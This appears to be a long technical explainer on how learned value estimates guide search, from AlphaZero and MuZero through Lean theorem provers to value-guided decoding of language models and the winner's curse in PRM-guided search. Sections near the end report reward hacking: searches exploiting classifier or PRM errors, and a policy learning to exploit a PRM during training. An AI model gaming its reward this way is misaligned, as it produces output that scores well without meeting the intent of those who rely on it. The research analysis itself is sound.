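AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, and it runs the search for both players at every move. For each position s, the program stores the search probabilities π. When the game ends, it also stores the result z from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's outputs p and v to reduce

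(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The middle term is smallest when the policy's probabilities p match the search probabilities π, so the policy learns to imitate the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The improved network guides the searches in the next games, and those searches give the policy better moves to imitate. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, with 800 simulations per move.

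The value head predicts the results of games in which both sides use search. Its estimates therefore apply to the network combined with search. If the policy played without search, the estimates could be wrong even in positions that were common in training.

Predicted value affects AlphaZero's choice of move directly, through the current search, and indirectly, through the policy trained on earlier searches. In the worked example with correct values, the search visits A three times and B seven times, so training moves the policy's probabilities for A and B from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.3 and 0.7. With the inflated value for A, the target is 0.8 and 0.2 instead. Suppose the policy learns that target fully and the value head is then corrected. A new search of ten simulations starts from priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and visits A six times and B four times, so AlphaZero still plays A because the policy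 reflects the old error. A search of 800 simulations would overcome the bad prior and give B about 727 visits.

AlphaZero's value errors don't cancel out on average, as the errors of a pure baseline do in PPO, because the value estimates help produce the probabilities that the policy copies. Training the value estimates on the actual results of games limits the damage. If an inflated estimate leads the program to play A often, the program will keep getting poor results after A, and those results will lower the estimate. This correction only works for positions that come up in training. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any move.

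The two outputs also influence each other through the layers they share. Silver and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with a combined network, training both on the same games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and it played about 600 rating points stronger. They attribute this partly to faster computation, but mainly to one representation having to serve both purposes.

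MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, keeps this loop without needing the rules of the game. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position each move leads to. MuZero instead learns a function that takes an internal representation of the situation and a possible action, and outputs the next representation and the expected reward. Policy and value heads compute move probabilities and a value from each representation. Training only requires the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities to be accurate for five steps ahead, so the representations don't have to describe the board or screen.

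Atari games can run to 108,000 frames, and MuZero doesn't wait for the final score to train its value head. Its target is the reward over the next n steps plus the value that the search found at the end of them:

z(t) = u(t+1) + γu(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) u(t+n) + γ^n ν(t+n)

Here u is the reward received and ν is the average value at the root of the search. In these games the value estimate helps choose actions, shapes the policy and forms part of its own training target, so an error in one estimate can also pass to another.

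### How much does search add at play time?

The AlphaGo Zero experiments include a player that uses the trained network without search. It plays the move with the highest policy probability, so the value head has no effect on its play. Silver and colleagues rated this player at 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 for the full program at five seconds per move. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. A gap of 2,130 would mean odds of more than 100,000 to 1, which are too long to check by playing games.

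The player without search was still strong. Its rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Removing the search takes away both the lookahead and the value estimates that guide it, so the 2,130-point difference reflects the loss of both. The value estimates had also improved the policy during training, so the 3,055 rating includes some of their contribution.

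Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving as they raised its thinking time from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. Across 57 Atari games, its score rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, where the policy alone chooses the action. The researchers suggest that by the end of training, the policy had learned most of what the search could offer.

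Search during training mattered more. A version of MuZero trained with Q-learning and no search learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly than the original and ended with a much lower score. With search, MuZero learned the game effectively even with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight possible actions.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) more carefully separated the role of search in learning from its role in acting. They trained versions of MuZero that used search in different places, on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scored each version on a scale where 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of full MuZero.

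| Full search in training | Search when tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a one-step lookahead for the policy's targets | No | 46.7% |
| To compute the policy's targets | No | 68.5% |
| To choose actions | No | 66.7% |
| For both | No | 90.3% |
| For both | Yes | 100% |

The last two rows show the effect of search at decision time most directly, because their training is the same. Search at test time adds just under 10 points to the median, while using full search in training adds over 40. But results differ widely between tasks. Search at test time helped a great deal in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, and little elsewhere. The large gap in AlphaGo Zero's ratings fits this pattern, since Go is one of the games where looking ahead during play helps most.

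These experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used agents trained for a single game or task. They still show that a value estimate can have most of its effect through training, even in a system built to search at every move.

### What the learned model can support

MuZero's search relies on its own predictions of what follows each action, and errors in those predictions can build up over a long line of play. Hamrick and colleagues tested trained agents with up to 625 simulations per move, several times more than most of them had used in training. The median score fell 4.7 points below the usual level. They also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts outcomes without error, but this improved results by only about 2 points over the usual level. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information that a player wouldn't have,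 such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

They then put agents trained on a simplified Pac-Man into unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, searching helped slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. With the simulator, scores didn't decline until 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator represents the maze exactly, the remaining decline must come from the value estimates and the policy. Even at its best, the search did much worse than an agent trained directly on those mazes.

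The clearest evidence about value errors comes from an experiment in which Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which explores all actions equally and ignores the policy's priors. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five steps of this search try each action once, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. This agent did far worse than the policy alone.

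One explanation is that the value estimates are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes, which seldom appear in the training data. A search that tries every action therefore tends to choose one whose value is greatly overestimated. The policy prior in the PUCT rule normally keeps the search away from rarely taken actions, so MuZero's value estimates are useful for choosing actions mainly when the policy has already narrowed the choice.

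### Systems that still search with a value network

The main recent use of this method outside games is proving theorems. Lean is a formal language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state is the list of goals still to prove, and an action is a tactic, a command that closes a goal or turns it into simpler ones. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's training method and searches over proof steps in Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, and a geometry program solved a fourth. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

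*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) credits AlphaProof with adding an AlphaZero-style value network to earlier forms of proof search. The network estimates how much work remains. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), an estimate near 0 means the proof is almost complete, and a large negative estimate means it is far from complete or at a dead end.

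In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) present an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. They point out that a chess program has to commit to a move and then search again after the reply, while a prover runs one search per theorem and can abandon any line, losing only the time spent on it. To make use of this, the search keeps sampling new tactics for states it has visited often.

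Changing the value output would still change which tactic the prover tries next, so the prover also uses value estimates at decision time. But errors do less harm here than in chess. An inflated estimate can waste hours on a hopeless line, but it can't make a false proof pass, because Lean checks the result. A chess program plays its move without a comparable check.

Proofs also need a different kind of backup. A tactic may split one goal into several, such as the base case and the inductive step of an induction, and the prover must prove all of them. *REAP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) gives such a split the value of its hardest unsolved part. If one part needs an estimated three more steps and another seven, the split has a value of −7, whereas averaging would give −5. The search also visits the hardest part first, so parts with lower values get more search, because failure on any part makes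 work on the others useless.

Wang and colleagues train their model, Reaper-1, much like AlphaZero. The search finds proofs, the policy learns the tactics in them, and the value head learns how many steps remained at each point. The finished prover uses the same search. Reaper-1 trains only on successful proofs, whereas AlphaZero's value head also learns from lost games, so Reaper-1's value head has to extrapolate when the search enters a dead end.

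Reaper-1 has 1.7 billion parameters and solved 79.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test of competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each. NanoProof reached 50.8% with 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Both scored lower than provers that use large language models to write proofs as text, for which Kripner and Straka cite 88.1% (Goedel-Prover-V2) and 99.6% (Seed-Prover). They consider it an open question whether small models with a search can compete with these provers given the same amount of computation, and they think the best approach may combine the two.

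*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Harmonic's Aristotle as a system that combines MCTS with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. Using MCTS doesn't by itself imply a learned value estimate, since a search can score positions in other ways, such as the fast games used in early versions of AlphaGo. BFS-Prover has no value network and always extends the most promising unfinished proof. Its developers argue that with a strong pretrained policy, this simple method can outperform MCTS. Kripner and Straka note that nobody has yet established whether the same holds for a prover that splits its goals and has a trained value estimate.

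## What changes when a language model's text is chosen with a value estimate?

A language model can write without a value estimate, but developers can add one after training to choose among the model's possible outputs. The simplest methods apply it once, to finished answers. Others apply it during the writing, which produces text the model would rarely have written without it. In the best-documented case, using a PPO value network that developers normally delete raised the share of texts that met the goal from about half to nearly nine in ten. But the measure of success was closely tied to the reward the network had learned to predict.

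### From one choice per answer to one per token

In best-of-n, the model writes n complete answers to the same prompt, a reward model or value model scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this one of the most widely used ways to improve answers without further training, though a very large n can make answers worse when the scores are imperfect. This is decision-time use because changing a score can change which answer the user gets. The scores don't affect the candidates, which all come from the unaided policy, so they can't produce a good answer if none of the candidates is good.

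A weighted majority vote is a variant for questions with short final answers. The program groups the solutions that reach the same answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. This reduces the effect of a single solution with an inflated score.

Step-level beam search uses value estimates to choose among unfinished answers. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with a budget of N samples and a width w. The program keeps N/w unfinished answers, samples w continuations of each, scores all N results and keeps the best N/w for the next round. For example, with N = 4 and w = 2, it keeps two unfinished answers. If the continuations of the first have estimated chances of success of 0.7 and 0.4, and those of the second have 0.8 and 0.75, the program keeps both continuations of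 the second and abandons the first. A process reward model (PRM) often supplies the scores, with each line of the solution as a step.

At every token, token-level reweighting multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor that grows with the candidate's estimated value, then samples from the result. MCTS also uses the estimate at every token but looks further ahead. Before choosing each token, it runs many simulations with the same stages as AlphaZero's search, then chooses based on visit counts.

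Using a value estimate to choose tokens as the text is written can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy problem in which the model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and only an answer without a c earns a reward. About one in 3,300 answers of 20 letters contains no c, so a program that scores only finished answers would have to sample around 66,000 letters on average to find one. With accurate values, a program can reject each c as soon as the model samples it, and it needs 30 letters on average. The saving depends on the accuracy of the values, because small errors can add up when the estimate affects every token.

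### The rule behind reweighting

How much should a token's value change its probability? A standard answer treats this as a trade between higher value and staying close to the original model. Let π_ref be the reference policy, which gives the original probabilities. At one point in the text, we look for new probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

The first sum is the expected value of the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Now define

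π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) = β log[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β log Z

If we put this in place of Q(a) in the first formula, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π*(a)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is 0 only when they are equal. So π* is the best choice, and it is proportional to the reference policy times exp(Q/β).

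In the earlier addition problem, the value was 0.9 after the line "17 + 25 = 42" and 0.2 after "17 + 25 = 32". Suppose these are the only two lines the model might write, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Reweighting raises the probability of the correct line to 0.73 at β = 1, 0.84 at β = 0.5, and above 0.999 at β = 0.1. Only differences in value matter, so adding the same amount to both values leaves the probabilities unchanged.

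This derivation treats the choice as the only one that the program will reweight. When it reweights every later choice too, a different Q is needed. Rohatgi and colleagues start from the best distribution over whole answers, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that continue in a given way leads back to the same rule for each token, but with

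Q_β(s,a) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The average is over the answers that the reference policy would write after taking action a in state s. Q_β is higher than the ordinary expected reward because it includes the gain from later reweighting. At β = 0.1, the values of the two lines become 0.99 and 0.84 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. The wrong line then keeps a probability of 0.14, which is also the share of correct answers that contain it. Using ordinary expected rewards in the formula at every token therefore pushes the text further from the reference policy than β is meant to allow.

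PPO's usual reward includes a per-token penalty that imposes the same trade-off. If PPO training reached its optimum exactly, the trained policy would already be π*, and reweighting the original model with accurate values would only reproduce it. Using PPO's value network at decoding can therefore help by making up for training that stopped early or by increasing reward further than the penalty would justify.

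### Reusing a PPO value network

Liu and colleagues tested this reuse with PPO-MCTS, their tree search method that uses the policy and value networks from the same PPO run. Their main task was to continue a negative prompt in a positive tone, or the reverse. The policy was GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model, which they trained for 100 PPO steps with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. Each continuation was at most 20 tokens long, and the search ran 50 simulations before choosing each token.

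The search uses AlphaZero's PUCT rule, but text and PPO's rewards required several changes. A language model has far too many possible tokens to put in a tree, so each new position gets only the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probability, with k = 50 in this task. When a simulation reaches the token that ends the text, it stops expanding and passes the result back. The search also has no opponent, so estimates don't change sign on the way up the tree. Since PPO charges a penalty at every token, the Q for a token is

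Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV̄(s′)

where r(s,a) is the penalty, counted as a negative reward, and V̄(s′) is the average value in the part of the tree that follows.

The change that mattered most was to the starting value of tokens the search hasn't tried yet. AlphaZero starts every new move with Q at 0, which works because its values lie between −1 and 1. PPO's values can be in the tens. Suppose the search has tried one token 49 times with an average value of 12, while an untried token with a prior of 0.2 has a Q of 0. With the constant c at 8, as in these experiments, the untried token has a bonus of 8 × 0.2 × √49 = 11.2, which is still less than 12, so the search would keep choosing the first token. Liu and colleagues instead start each new token with the value of the position before it. Without this change, the success rate was 7 points lower even with the best setting of c. With c at 8, leaving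 it out also reduced the share of distinct word pairs, a measure of variety, from 0.79 to 0.36.

The results for positive sentiment compare this search with simpler uses of the same networks and with longer training. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Texts with positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
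| PPO policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of 50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model token by token, no search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| MCTS with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| MCTS with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO policy alone, 4 times more training steps | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO policy alone, 9 times more training steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |

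For negative sentiment, search raised success from 65.3% to 91.1%. Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity by sampling 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging the highest toxicity scores across prompts. Search lowered this average from 0.188 to 0.124, compared with 0.178 for best-of-20.

The last row of the table shows that, with enough extra training, the policy alone reached almost the same success rate as the original policy with search, although its text was less fluent. So more PPO training could have improved the original policy considerably, and search at decoding made up much of that difference. Combining search with the longer training gave a success rate of 96.2%, higher than either alone.

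Part of the gain may not come from the value estimates. Liu and colleagues also ran the search with one simulation and one candidate token, so the estimates couldn't affect the choice. The program then always takes the policy's most likely token, and 64.1% of its texts were positive. Compared with that result, the full search added about 23 points, not 34. However, the single-candidate texts had almost no variety, so they wouldn't suit a user who wants varied text.

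The gains were smaller on the other two tasks. When one model generated relevant facts to help another answer common-sense questions, search raised accuracy from 58.7% to 59.1%, compared with 55.1% when no facts were generated. In a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75 and the win rate with human raters by 5 points.

Choosing each token with the value model, without any search, cut the chatbot's reward from 1.72 to 0.89. The program kept the policy's k most likely tokens, then sampled among them by value alone, ignoring the probabilities the policy gave them. The exponential rule derived above always multiplies by the reference probability, so this result isn't strong evidence against token-level reweighting. It shows the danger of letting the value estimate override the policy. MuZero likewise did badly when its search ignored the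 policy's priors.

Search is also slow. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, where S is the number of simulations per token, which makes it 100 times as long in the sentiment task. Reusing part of the search tree for the next token can save some of this work. They also warn that if someone tampers with the value model, the search could lead the policy to write harmful text it wouldn't otherwise write.

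### Who judged the text?

The success rates of 52.4% and 86.7% are based on a sentiment classifier's scores, not human judgments. The same classifier provides the training reward, a design Liu and colleagues took from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for steering text. For toxicity, Google's online scoring service, Perspective API, is used for both the reward and the evaluation. The value network had learned to predict the classifier's score, so a search guided by the network should raise that score. If the classifier mistakes some odd phrasing for positive sentiment, the search can exploit the mistake and the success rate will still rise.

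The human ratings are a better check. Three raters compared each pair of texts, one from the policy alone and one from PPO-MCTS, and could rate them equal.

| Which text is ... | Policy alone | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| More positive (positive task) | 27% | 49% |
| More fluent (positive task) | 37% | 50% |
| More on topic (positive task) | 44% | 37% |
| More negative (negative task) | 29% | 47% |
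| More fluent (negative task) | 44% | 34% |
| More on topic (negative task) | 50% | 30% |
| Less toxic (toxicity task) | 19% | 27% |
| More on topic (toxicity task) | 37% | 45% |

Raters found that the search moved sentiment in the intended direction, so the gain isn't just an artefact of the classifier. But they found the steered text less on topic in both sentiment tasks, by 20 points in the negative one. A reward based only on sentiment doesn't train the value network to favour continuations that fit the prompt. The penalty for diverging from the original model helps, but evidently not enough here. The reduction in toxicity was also less striking to raters, who judged most pairs equally toxic.

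### Why unfinished text calls for a value model

A reward model could also guide the search, and developers usually have one already. Liu and colleagues prefer a value model because it is trained on unfinished text, whereas a reward model usually learns only from complete texts. A value model's estimates also take into account what this particular policy is likely to write next.

Suppose a review begins "The first hour was a mess, but". A sentiment classifier used as the reward model would probably give this opening a low score because its words are mostly negative. If the policy nearly always follows "but" with praise, the review will probably end up positive, and an accurate value estimate will be high. With a different policy that usually adds another complaint, the same opening should have a low value, though the classifier's score would not change.

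Keeping the search but replacing the value model with the reward model directly tests how much the value model contributes. In the sentiment task, positive sentiment fell from 86.7% to 81.0% and the text became less fluent. In the chatbot task, the average reward fell from 1.75 to 1.70, slightly below that of the policy alone. Unlike a comparison between search and plain sampling, this one changes only the scores inside the search, so it comes close to the alteration test. The value model helps, but in the sentiment task most of the improvement over the policy alone remains with the reward model in its place.

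The order reverses on finished text, where the value model was useless for picking the best of 50 complete continuations, while the reward model raised success to 72.2%. The likely reason is that PPO trains the value model only on the positions before each token. Liu and colleagues note that its output on finished text was never trained to match the reward. The often-quoted 51.5% for best-of-50 is therefore a weak baseline, and 72.2% is a fairer one. More than a quarter of the texts still failed, even though they were selected with the classifier that defines success. The policy apparently wrote no positive continuation in 50 attempts for many prompts. Search can do better because it can change direction partway through a text rather than only choose among finished ones.

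### Value-guided search for reasoning models

A single answer from a model that reasons at length can exceed 10,000 tokens, so running 50 simulations for each token would be far too slow. PRMs need text divided into steps, but long reasoning that backtracks and repeats itself is hard to divide. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling blocks of 4,096 tokens and using a value model only at the end of each block. The estimate therefore affects an answer of about 11,000 tokens only about three times.

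They trained this value model separately instead of taking it from PPO. Four DeepSeek models of different sizes wrote solutions to 45,000 mathematics problems. The researchers cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, write a new ending from each point. The value model then learned to predict whether the ending would be correct, incorrect or too long to finish, and the probability of "correct" is the value estimate. The estimate is for the small model's policy, even when a larger model wrote the beginning.

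On four high-school competitions from 2024 and 2025, a single answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 19.4% of the time on average. A majority vote over 256 answers raised this to 39.7%. Weighting the votes by value gave 43.2%, and also using the value model to choose blocks of text during generation gave 45.7%. About 20 points of the 26-point gain came from sampling many answers and voting, which needs no value estimate. Choosing blocks added 2.5 points, and the reported uncertainty was around 1 point for each figure.

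Wang and colleagues also kept the search and the weighted vote but chose the blocks at random. Accuracy fell at every budget they tried, so the value estimates had improved the text. Scoring the blocks took less than 1% of the computing needed to write them. Answers chosen with the value estimates were also about 12% shorter than the original model's, because the original model often rambled until it reached the length limit.

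The researchers tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that 4,096 worked best. Choosing more often, with shorter blocks, lowered accuracy. This may be because two short continuations of the same solution have nearly equal chances of success, so the value model's errors are larger than the difference between them. The toy problem with the forbidden letter avoids this difficulty because each c makes the answer fail immediately.

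The advantage also shrank as the language model got stronger. With a 7-billion-parameter model, value-guided search scored 56.4% and majority voting scored 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%, and the search did worse than majority voting on one of the four competitions (59.6% against 67.0%). The value model was trained on endings generated by the smallest model, so its estimates may not suit a language model that can recover from more mistakes. Wang and colleagues expect that new value models would have to be trained as language models improve.

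They found little benefit from guiding the same search with two existing 7-billion-parameter process reward models (PRMs), which gave scores of 40.2% and 41.6%. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) likewise found no significant gain over best-of-n from PRM-guided tree search.

### Agents that can't go back

MCTS is also harder to use with an agent that works in a computer terminal, because it has to return to the same state to try each alternative action. Returning is easy with text but often impractical once a command has deleted a file or sent a message. Best-of-n over whole attempts would need n separate copies of the computer, and an agent on a user's own machine has only one.

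In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposes four or eight actions at each turn, a second picks the one most likely to make real progress, and the agent executes only that action. On long terminal tasks this raised success by 5 to 10%. With only two proposals, the results were close to those of an ordinary agent.

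Earlier agents of this kind used a critic trained to estimate the chance of success after each action. Bhandari and colleagues instead use an ordinary language model, which compares the proposed actions and picks one without giving a value. According to their analysis, the new agent does at least as well as the unaided one if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero, measured against the unaided policy in the states the new agent reaches. The selector can meet this condition without estimating values, as long as its choices tend to agree with the true ones. In these tests, the selectors could complete 82% and 88% of the tasks by themselves, compared with 47% and 73% for the agents they guided, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model's judgement. The method needed so much extra computing that the researchers describe it as more of a thought experiment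 than a practical tool.

### What deployed models use

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek's main reasoning model with GRPO, which uses no critic, partly because a critic requires extra computation and can be inaccurate. Training therefore left no value network to reuse when generating text. The model writes longer answers to harder problems, and the researchers contrast this with majority voting and MCTS.

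Early in the project, the developers tried process reward models (PRMs) and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over tokens, then gave up both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, summarizes their reasons. PRMs failed because general reasoning doesn't divide into clear steps, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and the policy learns to exploit a PRM's errors during training. MCTS failed partly because the developers couldn't train a good enough value model, so the search didn't produce better data for the next round of training. These failures in one project don't prove that such methods can't work. Wang and colleagues later got gains from smaller DeepSeek models by using long blocks instead of steps or tokens, though they aimed to improve answers at decoding rather than to build a self-improving training loop.

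Some researchers still train critics for reasoning models but use them only in training. In *TPPO* (October 2026), for example, the critic adds up one number per token and converts the running total into a value between 0 and 1. Its value moved in the right direction 2 to 3 percentage points more often than an ordinary critic's. Although this critic wasn't built to guide decoding, a more accurate one of the same kind could in principle do so.

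DeepSeek's account doesn't show what other companies do. Unless a company discloses how it selects its model's output, outsiders can't tell whether a value estimate plays any part. Knowing how the company trained the model isn't enough, because developers can add a separately trained value model to any policy, or sample several answers and show the user only one. Outsiders can't run the alteration test on a closed model because they can't access the scores such a system would use, and they can't tell from the text alone whether it was the only candidate.

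## Does choosing by predicted value make its errors exploitable?

Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate makes errors easier to exploit. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and comparing more candidates makes it more likely that an overestimated one ranks first. Training can exploit errors in the same way if it pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, because that is also a search for high estimates.

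### The winner's curse

Suppose a language model writes ten solutions, each with a 50% chance of being right, and a value model estimates each chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.65, because the solutions are equally good and the most overestimated one ranks first. In general, if the errors have standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54σ on average with 10 equally good candidates and 2.51σ with 100.

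*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions. The bidder who most overestimates an item's worth tends to bid highest, and so wins and overpays.

In the example, the choice itself does no harm, since any of the ten solutions would have been as good. Now suppose that true quality also varies between candidates, with standard deviation τ. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds the average by two amounts:

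true quality above average: mτ²/√(τ² + σ²)

overestimate: mσ²/√(τ² + σ²)

Here m is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. When σ and τ are both 1, the true value of the best-scoring candidate is 1.09 above average with 10 candidates and 1.77 above with 100, although they score 2.18 and 3.55 above average. Half of the apparent gain is real, so more candidates still give a better winner. The winner's curse alone therefore makes selection less useful than it looks, but not harmful. Extra candidates make the result worse only if large overestimates are concentrated on bad candidates.

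Noise of the same size does much less damage in a baseline. Baseline estimates aren't compared with each other to choose an action, so none of them gets picked because of its error. Their errors also don't affect the average update, by the cancellation proof given earlier.

### When a dead end comes first

Selection errors cost more when the candidates are unfinished, because the program may discard the good ones and build on a bad one. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this risk for beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM). They call an unfinished solution, or prefix, viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. Any other prefix is a dead end. They write the PRM's score as

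V̂ = V + b + e

where V is the true value, b is a fixed bias of limited size, and e is noise. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent for each candidate. They also assume that σ and the limit on b never increase from one step to the next, since the outcome becomes clearer as a solution goes on.

In the simplest case, the program keeps only the prefix with the highest score. It then follows a dead end exactly when at least one dead end outscores every viable prefix. Joo and Klabjan prove that, for any number a, the probability of this is at least

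Φ(a)^N₁ × [1 − Φ(a + Γ/σ)^N₀]

There are N₁ viable prefixes and N₀ dead ends, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any dead end before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets noise above a cutoff set in the proof, and the second is the chance that at least one dead end gets noise that exceeds the cutoff by more than Γ.

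Suppose there are one viable prefix and nine dead ends, and each dead end's score is one σ lower before noise. A dead end then scores highest 66% of the time (the formula guarantees only about 40%). If the gap is three σ, this falls to about 10%. That is still a serious problem over a long solution, because the search can't recover from a dead end, so after ten such choices it is still on a viable path only 36% of the time.

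In the first case, guidance still does better than picking one of the ten prefixes at random, which would lead to a dead end 90% of the time. Joo and Klabjan warn that sampling more candidates may not solve the problem, because more dead ends then have a chance of a lucky score. But under their own noise assumption, a wider search is safer if the proportion of dead ends stays the same. With 10 viable prefixes and 90 dead ends at a gap of one σ, a dead end scores highest 47% of the time, down from 66% with ten prefixes.

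The definition of a dead end is also hard to apply to models that correct themselves. A model that has written "17 + 25 = 32" can correct the mistake two lines later and still reach 50, so the prefix is viable. For such models, keeping a prefix with a low chance of success is a bigger risk in search than entering a true dead end.

### Choosing prefixes that differ

The assumption of independent noise leaves out another problem. A PRM that overrates one prefix will probably overrate others that resemble it, and near-copies of the same mistake can then fill every place in the beam. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, which they call maximin search, keeps the set of prefixes that maximizes

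Σ V̂(i) − B √(Σ K(i,j))

The first sum adds up the scores of the prefixes in the set. The second runs over every pair, including each prefix paired with itself. K measures how similar two prefixes are in the PRM's internal representation, from near 0 for unrelated prefixes to 1 for identical ones, and B reflects how large the PRM's errors might be. The penalty is 2B for two identical prefixes and about 1.41B for two unrelated ones. The program will therefore replace a near-copy with an unrelated prefix if that lowers the total score by less than 0.59B.

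If the PRM's errors vary smoothly across similar prefixes, and B correctly bounds their size, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could have. The rule has no effect on a search that keeps a single prefix, because the penalty is then B for every prefix.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small language models and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, using 16 or 64 parallel solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 0.6 to 4.4 points higher than ordinary PRM-guided beam search and 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than best-of-n. It added 0.27% to the running time with 16 solutions. In a test on 100 problems, they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost 1.4%.

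The headline average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary beam search makes the gains look larger than they are, because it is a relative figure and depends heavily on two AIME sets of only 30 problems each. On one set, solving about two more problems raised the score from 8.9% to 16.7%, which counts as an 88% improvement. The paper also reports one AIME result as rising from 6.7% to 13.3% in the text but from 7.8% to 8.9% in the table.

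### Tree search on 23 mathematics benchmarks

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi made a broader comparison, averaging accuracy over 23 benchmarks. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and the PRM released for it.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, by PRM score at the end | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | 71.2% |
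| Best of 6 next steps, one path | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 next steps, one path | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and MCTS aren't statistically significant, so using the PRM at every step gave no significant gain over using it once at the end. The tree searches also had to generate far more text. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 didn't help either, as we would expect if the additional high scores were mostly errors. The 0.4-point drop is too small to show that the extra candidates did harm.

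Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree. It finished fewer solutions than the other methods, so its 46.0% may be partly due to problems it never answered. The last row of the table shows how often the PRM missed a correct solution. On about 7% of problems, at least one of the language model's eight attempts was correct, but best-of-8 returned a wrong one.

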